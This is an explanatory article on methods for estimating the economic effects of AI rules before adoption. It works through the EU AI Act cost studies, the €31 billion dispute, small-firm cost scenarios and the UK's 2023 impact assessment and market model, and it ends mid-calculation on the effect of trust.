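# Methods for estimating the economic effects of AI policy before adopting it

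## What it means to estimate a rule's economic effects in advance

In an ex ante assessment, a government estimates a rule's effects before adopting it, including what the rule will cost, whom it will affect and what harm it will prevent. An ex post evaluation measures the effects once the rule is in force. Governments have long written ex ante assessments for rules on vehicle emissions or product labels, and they have recently begun to write them for rules on artificial intelligence (AI).

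Most of the methods are older than AI policy. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for the officials who prepare EU laws, covers methods ranging from multiplying hours of paperwork by an hourly wage to simulating a whole economy on a computer. Simulation models supported only a minority of the Commission's assessments, 16% between 2003 and 2018 and 25–30% from 2015 onwards.

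### Who has to produce an estimate, and when

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment* require officials to assess any initiative, including the detailed measures that the Commission adopts under existing laws, if it is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts. According to its page *Impact assessments*, the Commission publishes the result with its proposal and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which amend and pass EU laws. UK government guidance, *Types of assessment which may be required under the Better Regulation Framework*, similarly asks for a regulatory impact assessment where a regulation has a significant impact.

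The EU duty has two gaps. The first is for urgent matters. *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the European Commission's plan for reforming how it makes law, still lets the Commission skip its usual standards when a matter is extremely urgent. Officials must then produce a shorter analysis, which may appear up to three months after the Commission has adopted the proposal. A critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the reform legitimizes a habit of cutting assessments short. The second gap is for amendments. According to the Commission, the Parliament no longer assesses the effects of its own changes to a proposal, and the Council never has. The Brussels think tank Bruegel also finds that such assessments are few. A law can therefore come into force in a form whose costs nobody estimated.

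California's Senate Bill 617 of 2011, summarised on the California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations* page, requires a state agency to write a full assessment when it expects a regulation to have an economic impact above $50 million. The department's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for Major Regulations* (2014) sets out how to measure that impact. The agency looks for any 12-month period, up to a year after the regulation is fully in place, in which total costs or total benefits exceed the threshold. It may not subtract one from the other, so a regulation that costs businesses $60 million and saves them $60 million still needs an assessment. The agency must send the assessment to the department at least 60 days before giving formal notice of the regulation, and should compare the regulation with at least two alternatives where it can. The department then comments on whether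 the agency followed the instructions.

This procedure is not specific to AI. The assessments on the California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations SRIAs and Calendar* page for January to early July 2026 cover brush chippers, cannabis tracking and replacement tyres.

### A worked example: bias audits for software that screens CVs

Suppose a country is considering a rule for software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The rule would require every vendor to pay an independent auditor once a year to check whether its product treats applicants differently by sex or ethnic group. The figures that follow are invented.

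The official in charge first needs a baseline, which is the projected course of events without the rule. It usually differs from the situation today. The European Commission illustrates this in its toolbox with a rule that makes cars 10% more efficient. If people go on driving the same distance, emissions fall by about 10%. If traffic would have grown by 20% anyway, emissions end up roughly 8% above today's level, but still lower than without the rule. In the CV case, suppose vendors sell 40 products today, will sell 60 by the time the rule starts, and would have 15 of those audited anyway to reassure customers. The rule then causes 45 audits a year.

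Compliance cost is what firms spend on staff, audits, documents and systems to meet a rule. Each audit carries a fee of €80,000 and takes 500 hours of the vendor's staff time at €40 an hour, which adds €20,000. The rule leads to 45 additional audits a year, so the total is 45 × €100,000, or €4.5 million a year. Including the 15 voluntary audits by mistake would give €6 million, a third too much. The standard cost model works in the same way, multiplying the time a requirement takes by a wage and by the number of firms or systems affected. The arithmetic is easy, but finding out how long an audit takes a normally efficient firm usually means asking firms that may have an interest in the answer.

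**How far use of the software falls.** Estimating this requires more than the €4.5 million figure. If each product has 100 employers as customers and each pays €5,000 a year, an audit costs €1,000 per customer. If pass-through, the share of a cost that a firm shifts to its customers through higher prices, is 50%, the price rises by €500, or 10%. Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. With an elasticity of demand of −0.8, the 10% price rise reduces use by 8%, so 360 of the 4,500 affected employers give up the software, assuming none switches to a product whose vendor already had it audited. With an elasticity of −2, the number would be 900. To choose between those values, the official needs records of how buyers responded to earlier price changes, and there may be hardly any for a young product.

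The rule also has an opportunity cost, which is the value lost when a rule stops or delays an activity that would otherwise have happened. The 360 employers who leave were willing to pay €5,000 for the software but not €5,500, so it was worth about €5,250 to each of them on average. If an extra licence costs the vendor almost nothing to supply, society loses 360 × €5,250, or about €1.9 million a year. Assessments often leave this loss out, partly because nobody is invoiced for it. The higher price paid by the employers who stay only affects who bears the cost of the audits, so adding it to the €4.5 million would count the same money twice.

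**What happens to hiring and wages.** Employers without the software may take longer to fill posts, or may interview different people. Multiplying hours by wages cannot show this, and neither can a demand curve for software. The official needs evidence of what happened somewhere else, ideally from a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects one group and not a similar one. Suppose that a northern region of a neighbouring country introduced the same audits two years ago and the southern region did not. In the north, yearly hires per 1,000 jobs fell from 50 to 47. In the south they fell from 52 to 51. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group:

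(47 − 50) − (51 − 52) = −2

The estimated effect is two fewer hires per 1,000 jobs rather than three, because hiring was slowing in the south too. The same subtraction works for wages. If starting pay rose by 3% in the north and 4% in the south, the estimated effect is −1 percentage point. Both estimates depend on the assumption that, without the audits, hiring and pay would have changed by the same amount in both regions. Researchers can check whether this was true in earlier years if records go back far enough, but they cannot observe what would have happened in the north without the rule. If a rule takes effect across a whole country on the same day, they have to look for a comparison in places that adopted it later or firms that it affects less.

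A large effect at particular firms can also disappear in the national figures, because a job seeker whom one employer turns down may find work with another. The European Commission gives the example of training for the long-term unemployed, which may help the trainees find work but leave total unemployment unchanged, because they take jobs that others would have had. To trace such effects through an economy, officials sometimes use a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, a numerical model of a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

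A result from the neighbouring country also may not apply at home. External validity is how far a result found in one place, time or group holds in another. Every ex ante assessment that uses evidence from a past event depends on it, since the rule under study does not exist yet. The California Department of Finance addresses one form of the problem in its instructions. It writes that an agency that takes the value of a benefit from a study of another policy should describe how it allowed for differences in population, time span and other conditions.

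To value the avoided discrimination, the official first has to estimate how many people the audits would protect, perhaps by feeding the software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the software unfairly rejects 2,000 qualified applicants a year and the audits would lead vendors to prevent a quarter of those cases, they would protect 500 applicants a year. Putting a monetary value on that protection is much harder. Lost earnings are measurable, but when one applicant gets the job another does not, so much of the gain is a transfer between people. Unequal treatment is also a wrong in itself, and it has no market price.

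Economists have two main ways to value things without a price. They can infer a value from behaviour in a related market (revealed preference), as when they estimate the cost of noise from house prices near an airport, or they can ask people in a survey what they would pay (stated preference). The Commission regards revealed preference as more reliable, but it is hard to think of a market in which people buy protection from a biased CV filter. Its toolbox allows officials to leave such a benefit in its own units, here 500 people a year. They can then use a break-even analysis, which calculates how much harm a rule must prevent for its benefits to equal its cost. Leaving aside hiring and wages, the audits and the lost use of the software cost about €6.4 million a year, so the rule breaks even if preventing one case of discrimination is worth about €12,800. Ministers must still judge whether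 it is worth that much.

Costs and benefits also arrive in different years. Discounting converts future sums into present ones by dividing an amount due in *n* years by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the discount rate. For EU policy, the European Commission recommends 3% after inflation, down from 4% in its 2017 toolbox. At 3%, five yearly payments of €4.5 million, starting a year from now, have a present value of €20.6 million, compared with an undiscounted total of €22.5 million. The choice of rate hardly matters over such a short period but can decide the outcome over longer ones. For example, €1 million due in 50 years is worth about €228,000 today at 3% and about €8,500 at 10%. In one of the toolbox's examples, three options cost the same at the start but pay back at different speeds, and the slowest ranks first at a rate of 1% and last at 10%.

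### The effect of AI and the effect of a rule about AI

An assessment has to estimate what a rule does to output, jobs or pay, but much of the research an official would consult measures what AI does to them. Comunale and Manera (2024), in *The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, found studies in which firms that adopted machine learning raised sales per worker by between zero and 6.8%. They also found that regulators had mostly concentrated on subjects the academic literature had not explored. The gap remained two years later. Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, a review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, cite a difference-in-differences study in which employment and wages rose in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the work they cite on regulation is largely theoretical, such as an argument for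 taxing AI use at a rate that declines as its risks become clearer.

Getting from one to the other takes an extra step:

effect of the rule = (change in use × effect of using AI) + effect on those who keep using it

Suppose good research shows that CV-screening software shortens the time to fill a vacancy by five days. The audit rule leads 360 of the 6,000 employers who use such software (6%) to give it up, so the average delay across all 6,000 is 0.3 days rather than five. Even that is probably too high, because employers who give up the software over a price rise of €500 are likely to be the ones who gained least from it. The last term of the equation is even harder to estimate, because audited software may rank applicants differently from the software that the researchers studied, and no study of unaudited products can show how. Use of the software might even rise if audits persuade wary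 employers to buy it.

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for that work. Officials can use these scores to decide which workers to look at, but the scores don't measure how a rule would change what employers do.

| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cost model | What will firms spend to comply? | Hours, wages and fees; number of firms or systems; share that would act anyway |
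| Pass-through and elasticity estimates | How far will prices rise and use fall? | Prices and sales, including responses to earlier price changes |
| Difference-in-differences | What did a similar rule or event do to hiring, wages or other outcomes? | Outcomes before and after, for an affected and a comparison group |
| CGE model | How do the effects spread through the economy? | Trade between industries, elasticities, and an estimate of the initial cost or gain |
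| Exposure score | Which occupations could AI affect? | Lists of tasks by occupation; ratings of what AI can do |
| Revealed or stated preference | What is a benefit without a price worth? | Behaviour in a related market, or survey answers |
| Break-even analysis | How much harm must the rule prevent? | The rule's cost, and either the number of cases or a value for each |

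## How the EU added up the costs of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Most other systems face few duties or none. The best-known cost figures come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced for the Commission. The study estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about 17% of the price of developing an AI system. Another think tank soon applied that percentage to all AI spending and got €31 billion over five years, about 13 times what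 the study's own assumptions give.

### From hours of work to 17% of a system's price

The standard cost model comes from the Netherlands, and most EU countries now use it. Renda and colleagues chose the German government's version, which has tables of how many minutes a business needs for an activity of low, medium or high complexity. The text of the AI Act had not yet appeared, so they priced the five requirements in the Commission's 2020 policy paper.

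The EU listed the tasks each requirement would create and split each task into activities such as reading the rule, checking data and holding meetings. It looked up the minutes for each activity and multiplied the total by €32 an hour, the average EU wage in information and communication. Then it added the cost of extra staff, software and outside testing. The requirement on training data, for example, involves nine tasks, from assessing the quality of a dataset to testing the system for risks. These take 5,180.5 minutes, or about 86 hours, which costs €2,763 at the hourly wage.

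| Requirement | Hours | Cost of the hours (€) | Extra staff and purchases (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | 2,763 | 0 | 2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37.2 | 1,190 | 3,200 | 4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | 3,627 | 0 | 3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | 864 | 6,900 | 7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | 2,533 | 8,200 | 10,733 |
| All five | 343.0 | 10,977 | 18,300 | 29,277 |

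The 343 hours account for less than 40% of the total. Most of the rest is a fifth of a full-time post (€12,800) and a security test (€5,000). The percentage comes from dividing the total by the price of a reference AI system, which Renda and colleagues set at €170,000:

€29,277 ÷ €170,000 = 17.2%

The study based its reference price of €170,000 on price ranges from AI vendors' websites, which ran from $6,000 to $300,000 for a custom system. It treats this price as a unit of value, so it assumes that the developer of a €340,000 system pays twice as much to comply. According to the study, the exact price matters little because the experts consulted judged the costs in relation to it. This holds only if compliance costs rise in proportion to price. Writing instructions for users, for example, may take about as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one. If a €50,000 system needed the same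 compliance work as the reference system, its developer would pay 59% of the system's price to comply, not 17%.

The estimate also depends on the assumed wage. Experts at the study's workshops said that €32 was too low for AI specialists, but Renda and colleagues kept it, arguing that these experts worked in the richer EU economies. Doubling the wage would raise the cost per unit to about €53,000, or 31% of the reference price, because the extra staff would also become more expensive.

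The 17% figure therefore applies to a developer that has an average high-risk system and does not already do any of the required work. It excludes certification, outside lawyers' fees and the value lost when a product reaches the market late. It also excludes the risk management system that the Commission added to the requirements in its 2021 proposal, and the rules for general-purpose models, which were added to the Act later.

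### From one system to the whole market

To scale the cost up, Renda and colleagues needed the size of the EU market. They took two commercial forecasts of world spending on AI and assumed that the EU accounts for 22% of it. In the higher forecast, which they considered more likely, EU spending rises from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025. The lower one reaches only €31.7 billion in 2025. Using the higher forecast, the calculation for 2025 runs as follows:

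- €66.3 billion of spending, divided by €170,000, gives about 390,000 units.
- At €29,277 each, these cost €11.4 billion.
- Subtracting the work that firms would do anyway leaves €7.3 billion.
- Counting only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk leaves €726 million.

In the third step, Renda and colleagues tried to measure costs against a baseline of the work firms would do without the law. They ranked industries by how intensively they use data, assuming that heavy users are better prepared. They set the saving for the IT industry, which ranked highest, at half of its cost. Transport scored about 11% as high, so it saved 11% of that half, or 5.6% of its cost. They then had the other industries catch up year by year, which raised the average saving from 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. The direction of these adjustments is plausible, but the limit of one half and the speed of catching up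 are assumptions.

The 10% share is also an assumption. Renda and colleagues write that the real proportion is unknown and will depend on how the law defines high risk.

Renda and colleagues then added the cost of certification. They assumed that an outside body would inspect every high-risk product, which would cost the developer €23,000, or €16,800 if the product already had to pass an inspection under another law. This adds €727 million in 2025 and brings the total to about €1.5 billion. About half of the total therefore depends on a procedure that may hardly exist. Experts told the study team that inspection bodies seldom if ever examine software products this way, because nobody can test software exhaustively and the inspectors fear liability for a missed defect.

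### The dispute over €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry US think tank, published its own estimate. A press release by its analyst Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also put the cost to a typical small or mid-sized firm at up to €400,000 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) adds that the estimate excludes harms the centre could not quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

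CEPS objected to this use of its work. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic supports this. In the higher forecast, EU spending over those five years totals €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. The yearly figures do not all match, however. For 2025, Mueller gives €10.9 billion and the study's tables give €11.4 billion.

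The predicted fall in investment depends on a further assumption, because a 17% cost does not by itself determine how far investment would drop. If developers passed the whole cost on to their customers, demand would need an elasticity of about −1.2 to fall by 20%.

CEPS's main objection was that the requirements apply only to high-risk systems. It cited the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which projected that these would make up 5–15% of all AI systems. Mueller told the news site Tech Monitor that the Commission's assumption of 10% was arbitrary, and that the sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy.

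CEPS had the stronger argument. The Act lists particular uses within a sector, so in education it covers software that grades students or decides admissions, but not a timetable planner. The 35% measures the size of the sectors, not the share of their AI spending that the law would cover. Even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, the five-year cost would be €11 billion, about a third of Mueller's figure.

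Mueller was right, though, that nobody had measured the 10%. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* summarises a later survey of over 100 AI startups in the EU, which suggested that 33% or more of systems might be high-risk. The 10% figure could therefore be far too low, but a survey of startups cannot establish the share for the whole market, since large firms do much of the spending and respondents had to guess how regulators would interpret the law.

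CEPS also argued that few firms would pay the full 17%, because any developer already does some of the work, such as checking that its product is accurate. The Commission made the same point to Tech Monitor, and Mueller replied that, if true, it would undermine the case for the law. A Commission official answered that protecting safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill.

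Both sides were talking about the baseline. If careful firms already test their products, the law costs them little, though it may still change what careless firms do. An assessment has to use the same baseline for costs and benefits. If it leaves out the cost of testing that firms would do anyway, it cannot count the harm that this testing prevents as a benefit of the law.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and updating products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set up the system and bring one product to market, plus €71,400 a year afterwards.

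According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller said his figure included the cost of quality management. The €400,000 for a single firm fits this, since it is close to the sum of €330,000 and €71,400. The €31 billion, however, follows from the 17% alone, without any spending on quality management. Commission staff said they had left the cost out of their own assessment because most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems.

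A Commission official went further, telling Tech Monitor that these companies would have no additional costs. The Commission's own support study contradicts this. It estimates that a firm that already has a quality management system would still pay €117,750–174,800 to upgrade it, have it audited and document one product. All these numbers are based on little evidence, mainly interviews with one expert on health software at Philips, who described the costs of the EU's rules for medical devices. Of 11 people who answered a questionnaire at a workshop, six thought the estimates were the most realistic.

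### Which assumption matters most

The following table shows the cost for 2021–2025 in billions of euros, recalculated from the study's higher market forecast. The first column of figures leaves out both existing compliance and certification.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Requirements only | After subtracting existing compliance | After adding certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (bottom of the Commission's range) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
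| 10% (support study) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 15% (top of the Commission's range) | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 35% (Mueller's sectors) | 11.0 | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| 100% (all AI) | 31.3 | 24.2 | 44.2 |

The high-risk share has the largest effect on the estimate. Changing it from 100% to 10% cuts the €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion. Allowing for existing compliance while keeping the share at 100% cuts it only to €24.2 billion. Using the lower market forecast reduces every compliance figure by more than half.

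The total cost of quality management is harder to work out because nobody estimated how many firms would have to set up a system from scratch. By the study's figures, every 1,000 such firms would spend €264–401 million in the first year, so 10,000 would spend €2.6–4.0 billion, roughly as much as the €3.1 billion for the five requirements at a 10% share. The Commission's decision to leave out quality management could therefore matter more than the allowance for existing compliance, which the two sides argued about more.

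Neither side's total shows what firms spent on the high-risk rules in those years. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk requirements had not applied by the end of 2025. Firms may still have spent money preparing for them.

All of these totals also leave out the value customers might lose when a company decides not to make a product because of the rules. Some of the companies that Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated systems altogether. Each company that does so lowers the total compliance cost, because it has nothing to comply with. If a rule drove every developer out of the market, its compliance cost would be zero. UK officials later criticised the approach on similar grounds, treating compliance cost as only a first step.

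### What a small firm would pay

The €400,000 drew as much attention as the €31 billion. In Mueller's example, it would take about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. Such a business would typically have up to 50 employees, while the underlying estimate is for a firm of 100. Renda and colleagues calculated costs separately for smaller firms, assuming that half of most set-up costs stay fixed and the other half shrinks with the number of staff. On that basis, a firm of 50 would pay €216,000–319,000 in the first year without an existing quality management system, or €159,000–202,000 with one. Much of this is a one-off expense, so the effect on profits would be smaller in later years.

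In 2022 the Italian consultancy Intellera tried to estimate the cost for a small or medium-sized AI developer in more detail. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues modelled a firm with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of about €23 million, and calculated its costs in four ways.

| Scenario | Method | Cost (€) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support study's cost per unit, applied to all revenue | 3,977,779 | 17.3% |
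| 2 | The same cost per unit, applied to research and development (R&D) spending | 610,947 | 2.7% |
| 3 | Software subscriptions, plus 4% of R&D spending | 301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b | As in 3, with public support centres doing some of the work | 229,444 | 1.0% |

In the first scenario, the firm would need about 71 full-time employees for compliance, more than it has developers. Pellegrino and colleagues consider this hardly feasible and attribute it to how the support study measures the market. Market forecasts include revenue from consulting, customer service and sometimes hardware, none of which has much to do with how hard an AI system is to document. They therefore replaced revenue with R&D spending, which they put at 15% of revenue, reducing the estimated cost by 85%.

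The third scenario adds up three costs instead of using a cost per unit: €146,400 for software subscriptions, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for certification, or €301,200 in total. The compliance figure is 4% of R&D spending, the middle of a 2–6% range that Pellegrino and colleagues describe as based on the evidence they collected. The total would be about €232,000 at 2% and €370,000 at 6%.

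The figure for software is less reliable than it looks. Nearly half of it is the €71,400 a year that the support study gives for maintaining a quality management system. That amount consists of €62,400 for one full-time employee and €9,000 for an annual audit, but Pellegrino and colleagues treat it as a subscription fee. They also exclude the one-off set-up cost, which was most of Mueller's €400,000. The €400,000 and the €301,200 therefore measure different things, and a firm starting from nothing could have to pay both the set-up cost and something like the €301,200.

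In the last scenario, European Digital Innovation Hubs, publicly funded centres that help firms adopt technology, take over all the record-keeping and half the work of informing users. This saves the firm about €72,000. The hubs would still have to do most of that work at taxpayers' expense, so the saving to society is much smaller unless they can do it more cheaply than the firm.

Pellegrino and colleagues say their model still needs empirical validation. Even so, in their exercise, estimates for the same firm and the same law vary by a factor of 17 depending on the method.

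### The old figures in a new debate

The €31 billion figure was back in a headline in March 2026, when the EU was negotiating changes to the AI Act. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called for a delay to the high-risk rules and lighter treatment of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. The article does not explain the figure. It also repeats two of Mueller's other numbers, a loss of up to 40% of a small firm's profits and a 20% fall in AI investment.

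Bonefeld-Dahl puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. The article attributes the lower figure to the 2021 support study, where it corresponds to the highest estimate for a firm of that size, which is for a firm with no quality management system. The higher figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry body.

Bonefeld-Dahl cites a DIGITALEUROPE estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year across the whole economy. Renda and colleagues gave the same number in 2021 as their upper estimate for the entire world in 2025, while their figure for the EU was €726 million. The two €3.3 billion figures may match by coincidence.

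These are industry estimates, not measurements of what firms have spent. The article's most useful evidence is the case of a manufacturer whose production stopped when animals set off safety barriers at night. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at the documentation and testing that the AI Act would require. The firm spent almost nothing on compliance, but its opportunity cost was the production that the camera would have saved. A standard cost model would not count this loss, though one case chosen by a lobby group cannot show how often such losses occur.

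### Counting the savings from simpler rules

The changes under negotiation were part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. The Commission estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, so it cannot be compared directly with the cost of the AI Act.

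Analysts usually estimate administrative savings by running the standard cost model in reverse, starting from the hours that firms no longer have to spend. Any errors in the original cost estimate carry over, so if the EU overstated the cost of a requirement when introducing it, it will also overstate the saving from removing it.

Based on the 2021 figures, dropping the record-keeping requirement for high-risk AI would save €4,390 per reference system. For 39,000 such systems in 2025, the savings would be €171 million, or about €109 million after subtracting the cost of records that firms would keep anyway. But the records are meant to let authorities check whether a system complies with the law. Without them, an applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system might never find out why, and the calculation doesn't include that loss.

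Under the study's higher forecast, delaying the high-risk rules for a year at the 2025 level of spending would save firms about €1.5 billion in compliance and certification. It would also delay any protection the rules provide. An estimate that includes only the savings will make any delay look beneficial, however long. The €5 billion figure for the simplification has the same limitation, since it covers administrative costs but not the value of protection. The simplification could still be justified, because some paperwork protects nobody, but the figure doesn't separate that paperwork from the rest.

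The EU adopted its changes to the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission's estimate covers the package it proposed and may not apply to the final law, because the Parliament and the Council rarely assess their own amendments.

Better figures won't be available until the high-risk rules apply. Providers will then have to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, which should give researchers a first count to compare with the 10% that Renda and colleagues assumed. To check the 343 hours, someone will have to ask firms how long the work took.

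## How the UK modelled the market for AI systems

The EU support study did not estimate how developers and customers would react to higher costs. The UK government tried to include some of these reactions in March 2023, when it compared ways of regulating AI. The *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), took its costs per system largely from the EU study. It also drew on *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), in which the consultancy Frontier Economics modelled the market where AI developers sell their products. The consultancy's project was small, valued at £74,970 in a contract notice from DCMS (2022), the digital and culture department that then ran AI policy.

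DSIT wrote the assessment for a public consultation. The department said that it could not yet estimate the effects accurately and was publishing numbers partly to show its method.

### The options and their costs

DSIT compared three options with doing nothing:

- **Option 1:** existing regulators, such as those for medicines or data protection, apply a set of principles on fairness, transparency and similar matters if they choose to.
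- **Option 2:** the same regulators have a legal duty to consider the principles, and a central team of about 50 people supports them. DSIT preferred this option.
- **Option 3:** a new AI regulator with 300 staff enforces requirements copied from the EU's draft AI Act.

The table shows DSIT's central estimates over ten years, in millions of pounds after discounting.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
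|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Time spent reading the rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Lost profit from prohibited systems | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Cost of regulators | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
| Benefit from greater trust in AI | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| Net result | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |

On these figures every option is worse than doing nothing, and option 2 is worse than option 1. DSIT preferred option 2 because of benefits it had not valued in money, mainly clearer rules for businesses and less harm to consumers. For option 2 to break even, those benefits would have to be worth about £41 million a year.

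DSIT gave one illustration of how large the benefits of regulation might be. An earlier study had estimated that workplace discrimination cost the UK £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that cost and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. DSIT left this benefit out of its totals. It could not say what period the £127 billion covered, because the earlier study was no longer online.

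Compliance costs 33 times as much under option 3 as under option 2. A factor of ten comes from assuming that firms under option 2 would spend 10% of what the EU rules would cost them per system. The rest comes from assuming that fewer firms would act under option 2, where the figures are 80% of AI businesses and 10% of the businesses that use AI, compared with 100% and 40% under option 3. DSIT gave all of these assumptions its lowest confidence rating and noted "No evidence to support this estimate" beside each.

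### How the market model works

Frontier Economics modelled two scenarios. The first resembles DSIT's option 3. In the second, existing regulators supervise AI, but every developer must meet minimum requirements. This makes it stricter than option 2, which places no new duties on firms. The baseline uses a forecast of business spending from DCMS's *AI activity in UK businesses* (2022). From this forecast, Frontier estimated that UK developers would earn £11.4 billion in 2023 and £24.4 billion in 2032 without new rules.

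The model then runs in two phases. In the first phase, developers and investors respond to the rules. Developers decide how much of the cost to pass on, whether to stay in the market and how much to cut from research and development (R&D). In the second, customers respond to the new prices and adjust their trust in AI.

**Prices and R&D.** Frontier Economics assumes that a developer with £100 of compliance costs passes on £50 through higher prices (a 50% pass-through). Customers respond by spending £25 less. The developer absorbs the other £50, half of it by cutting R&D. That £25 cut reduces revenue by a further £8–10 the following year.

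The consultants say their assumption about customers implies an elasticity of about −0.7, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in spending. At −0.7, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 7%, so total spending rises by about 2%. For total spending to fall by half of the cost passed on, the elasticity would have to be about −1.5. DSIT found little evidence to resolve this. In the research it cites, pass-through rates range from 20% to 100%, and elasticities for consumer spending are mostly between −0.5 and −1.5.

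In the model, a developer leaves the market if the cost it absorbs exceeds 10% of its revenue, the average UK profit margin. In the first scenario, complying with the high-risk requirements costs a small or medium-sized firm £33,906 per product. A small developer with two such products pays £67,812 and absorbs half, so it leaves if its revenue is below about £339,000. On the consultants' figures for 2020, about 10% of small high-risk developers would leave, compared with 5% of medium-sized ones and 1% of large ones. The small developers that left would account for less than 1% of their group's revenue, so their exit would barely change the total for the whole market.

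The true number could be higher. Frontier Economics assumed that firms' revenues were spread evenly within each size group, but acknowledged that many firms are actually near the bottom of their group's range.

DSIT expected option 2 to cost a small AI business about £1,000 in 2023. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees would bear 70% of the direct costs to AI businesses, although they earn 29% of the sector's revenue. DSIT still decided against exempting them, because a small company can build a risky system, such as one for a hospital or the electricity grid.

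**Prohibited systems.** DCMS rated the AI risk of each industry as low, medium or high and assumed that a ban would cover 2%, 5% or 10% of its developers, with an average of 3.25%. For simplicity, the model removes these firms, which would cut revenue by about £371 million in 2023. DSIT counted only the lost profit, which was a tenth of that revenue. Frontier Economics concluded that a ban would reduce the value of the market far more than any other measure, but this assumes that customers of a banned product would not buy another AI product instead.

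New rules can also create uncertainty that makes investors cautious. To estimate this effect, the consultants used an index of uncertainty about economic policy. The index rose by 0.19 in the month when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, and they assumed the same rise for EU-style AI rules. They took the effect of such a rise on investment from a study of Spanish firms and applied it for two years. The index rose by 2.57 at the time of the Brexit referendum, so using that as the precedent would have made the estimated effect about 13 times as large.

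Most of this modelling did not affect DSIT's totals. The totals include the effects of prohibition and trust, but DSIT discussed higher prices, lost investment and reduced innovation without quantifying them. The model also covers only part of the economy that the rules would affect. In DSIT's figures for 2023, businesses that use AI but do not sell it bear 91% of the compliance cost of option 3. Frontier Economics estimated what such firms would pay if they developed AI in-house, but not how they would react.

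### When trust outweighs cost

A compliance cost reduces supply, because developers need a higher price to sell the same amount. If regulation makes customers trust AI more, it also increases demand, because they buy more at any given price. Whether sales rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose developers sell 1,000 licences at £100 each. The numbers are invented, but chosen to give a pass-through of 50% and an elasticity of −0.7:

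demand = 1,700 − 7 × price

supply = 300 + 7 × price

A rule then adds £10 to the cost of each licence. If trust does not change, the price rises to £105 and sales fall to 965. The table shows what happens if greater trust also increases demand.

| Extra licences demanded at any given price | New price | Licences sold | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £105.00 | 965 | −35 |
| 20 | £106.43 | 975 | −25 |
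| 70 | £110.00 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | £112.14 | 1,015 | +15 |

DSIT's estimates for option 2 are just as sensitive to its assumptions about trust. Compliance would cost AI businesses £3.9 million in 2023, or 0.035% of their sales. With the same pass-through and elasticity, a 0.024% increase in demand would offset this. DSIT's central assumptions about trust imply an increase of 0.24%, and its low ones an increase of 0.02%. Excluding the effect of prohibition, sales therefore rise in the central case and fall very slightly in the low one.

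The example probably overstates how much prices would rise. Documenting an AI product costs about the same whether the developer sells ten copies or ten thousand, and such a fixed cost usually affects prices less than a cost per licence, unless it drives competitors out of the market.

### The evidence on trust

DSIT calculated the increase in demand under option 2 as follows:

0.05 points of trust × 40% × 0.12 = 0.24%

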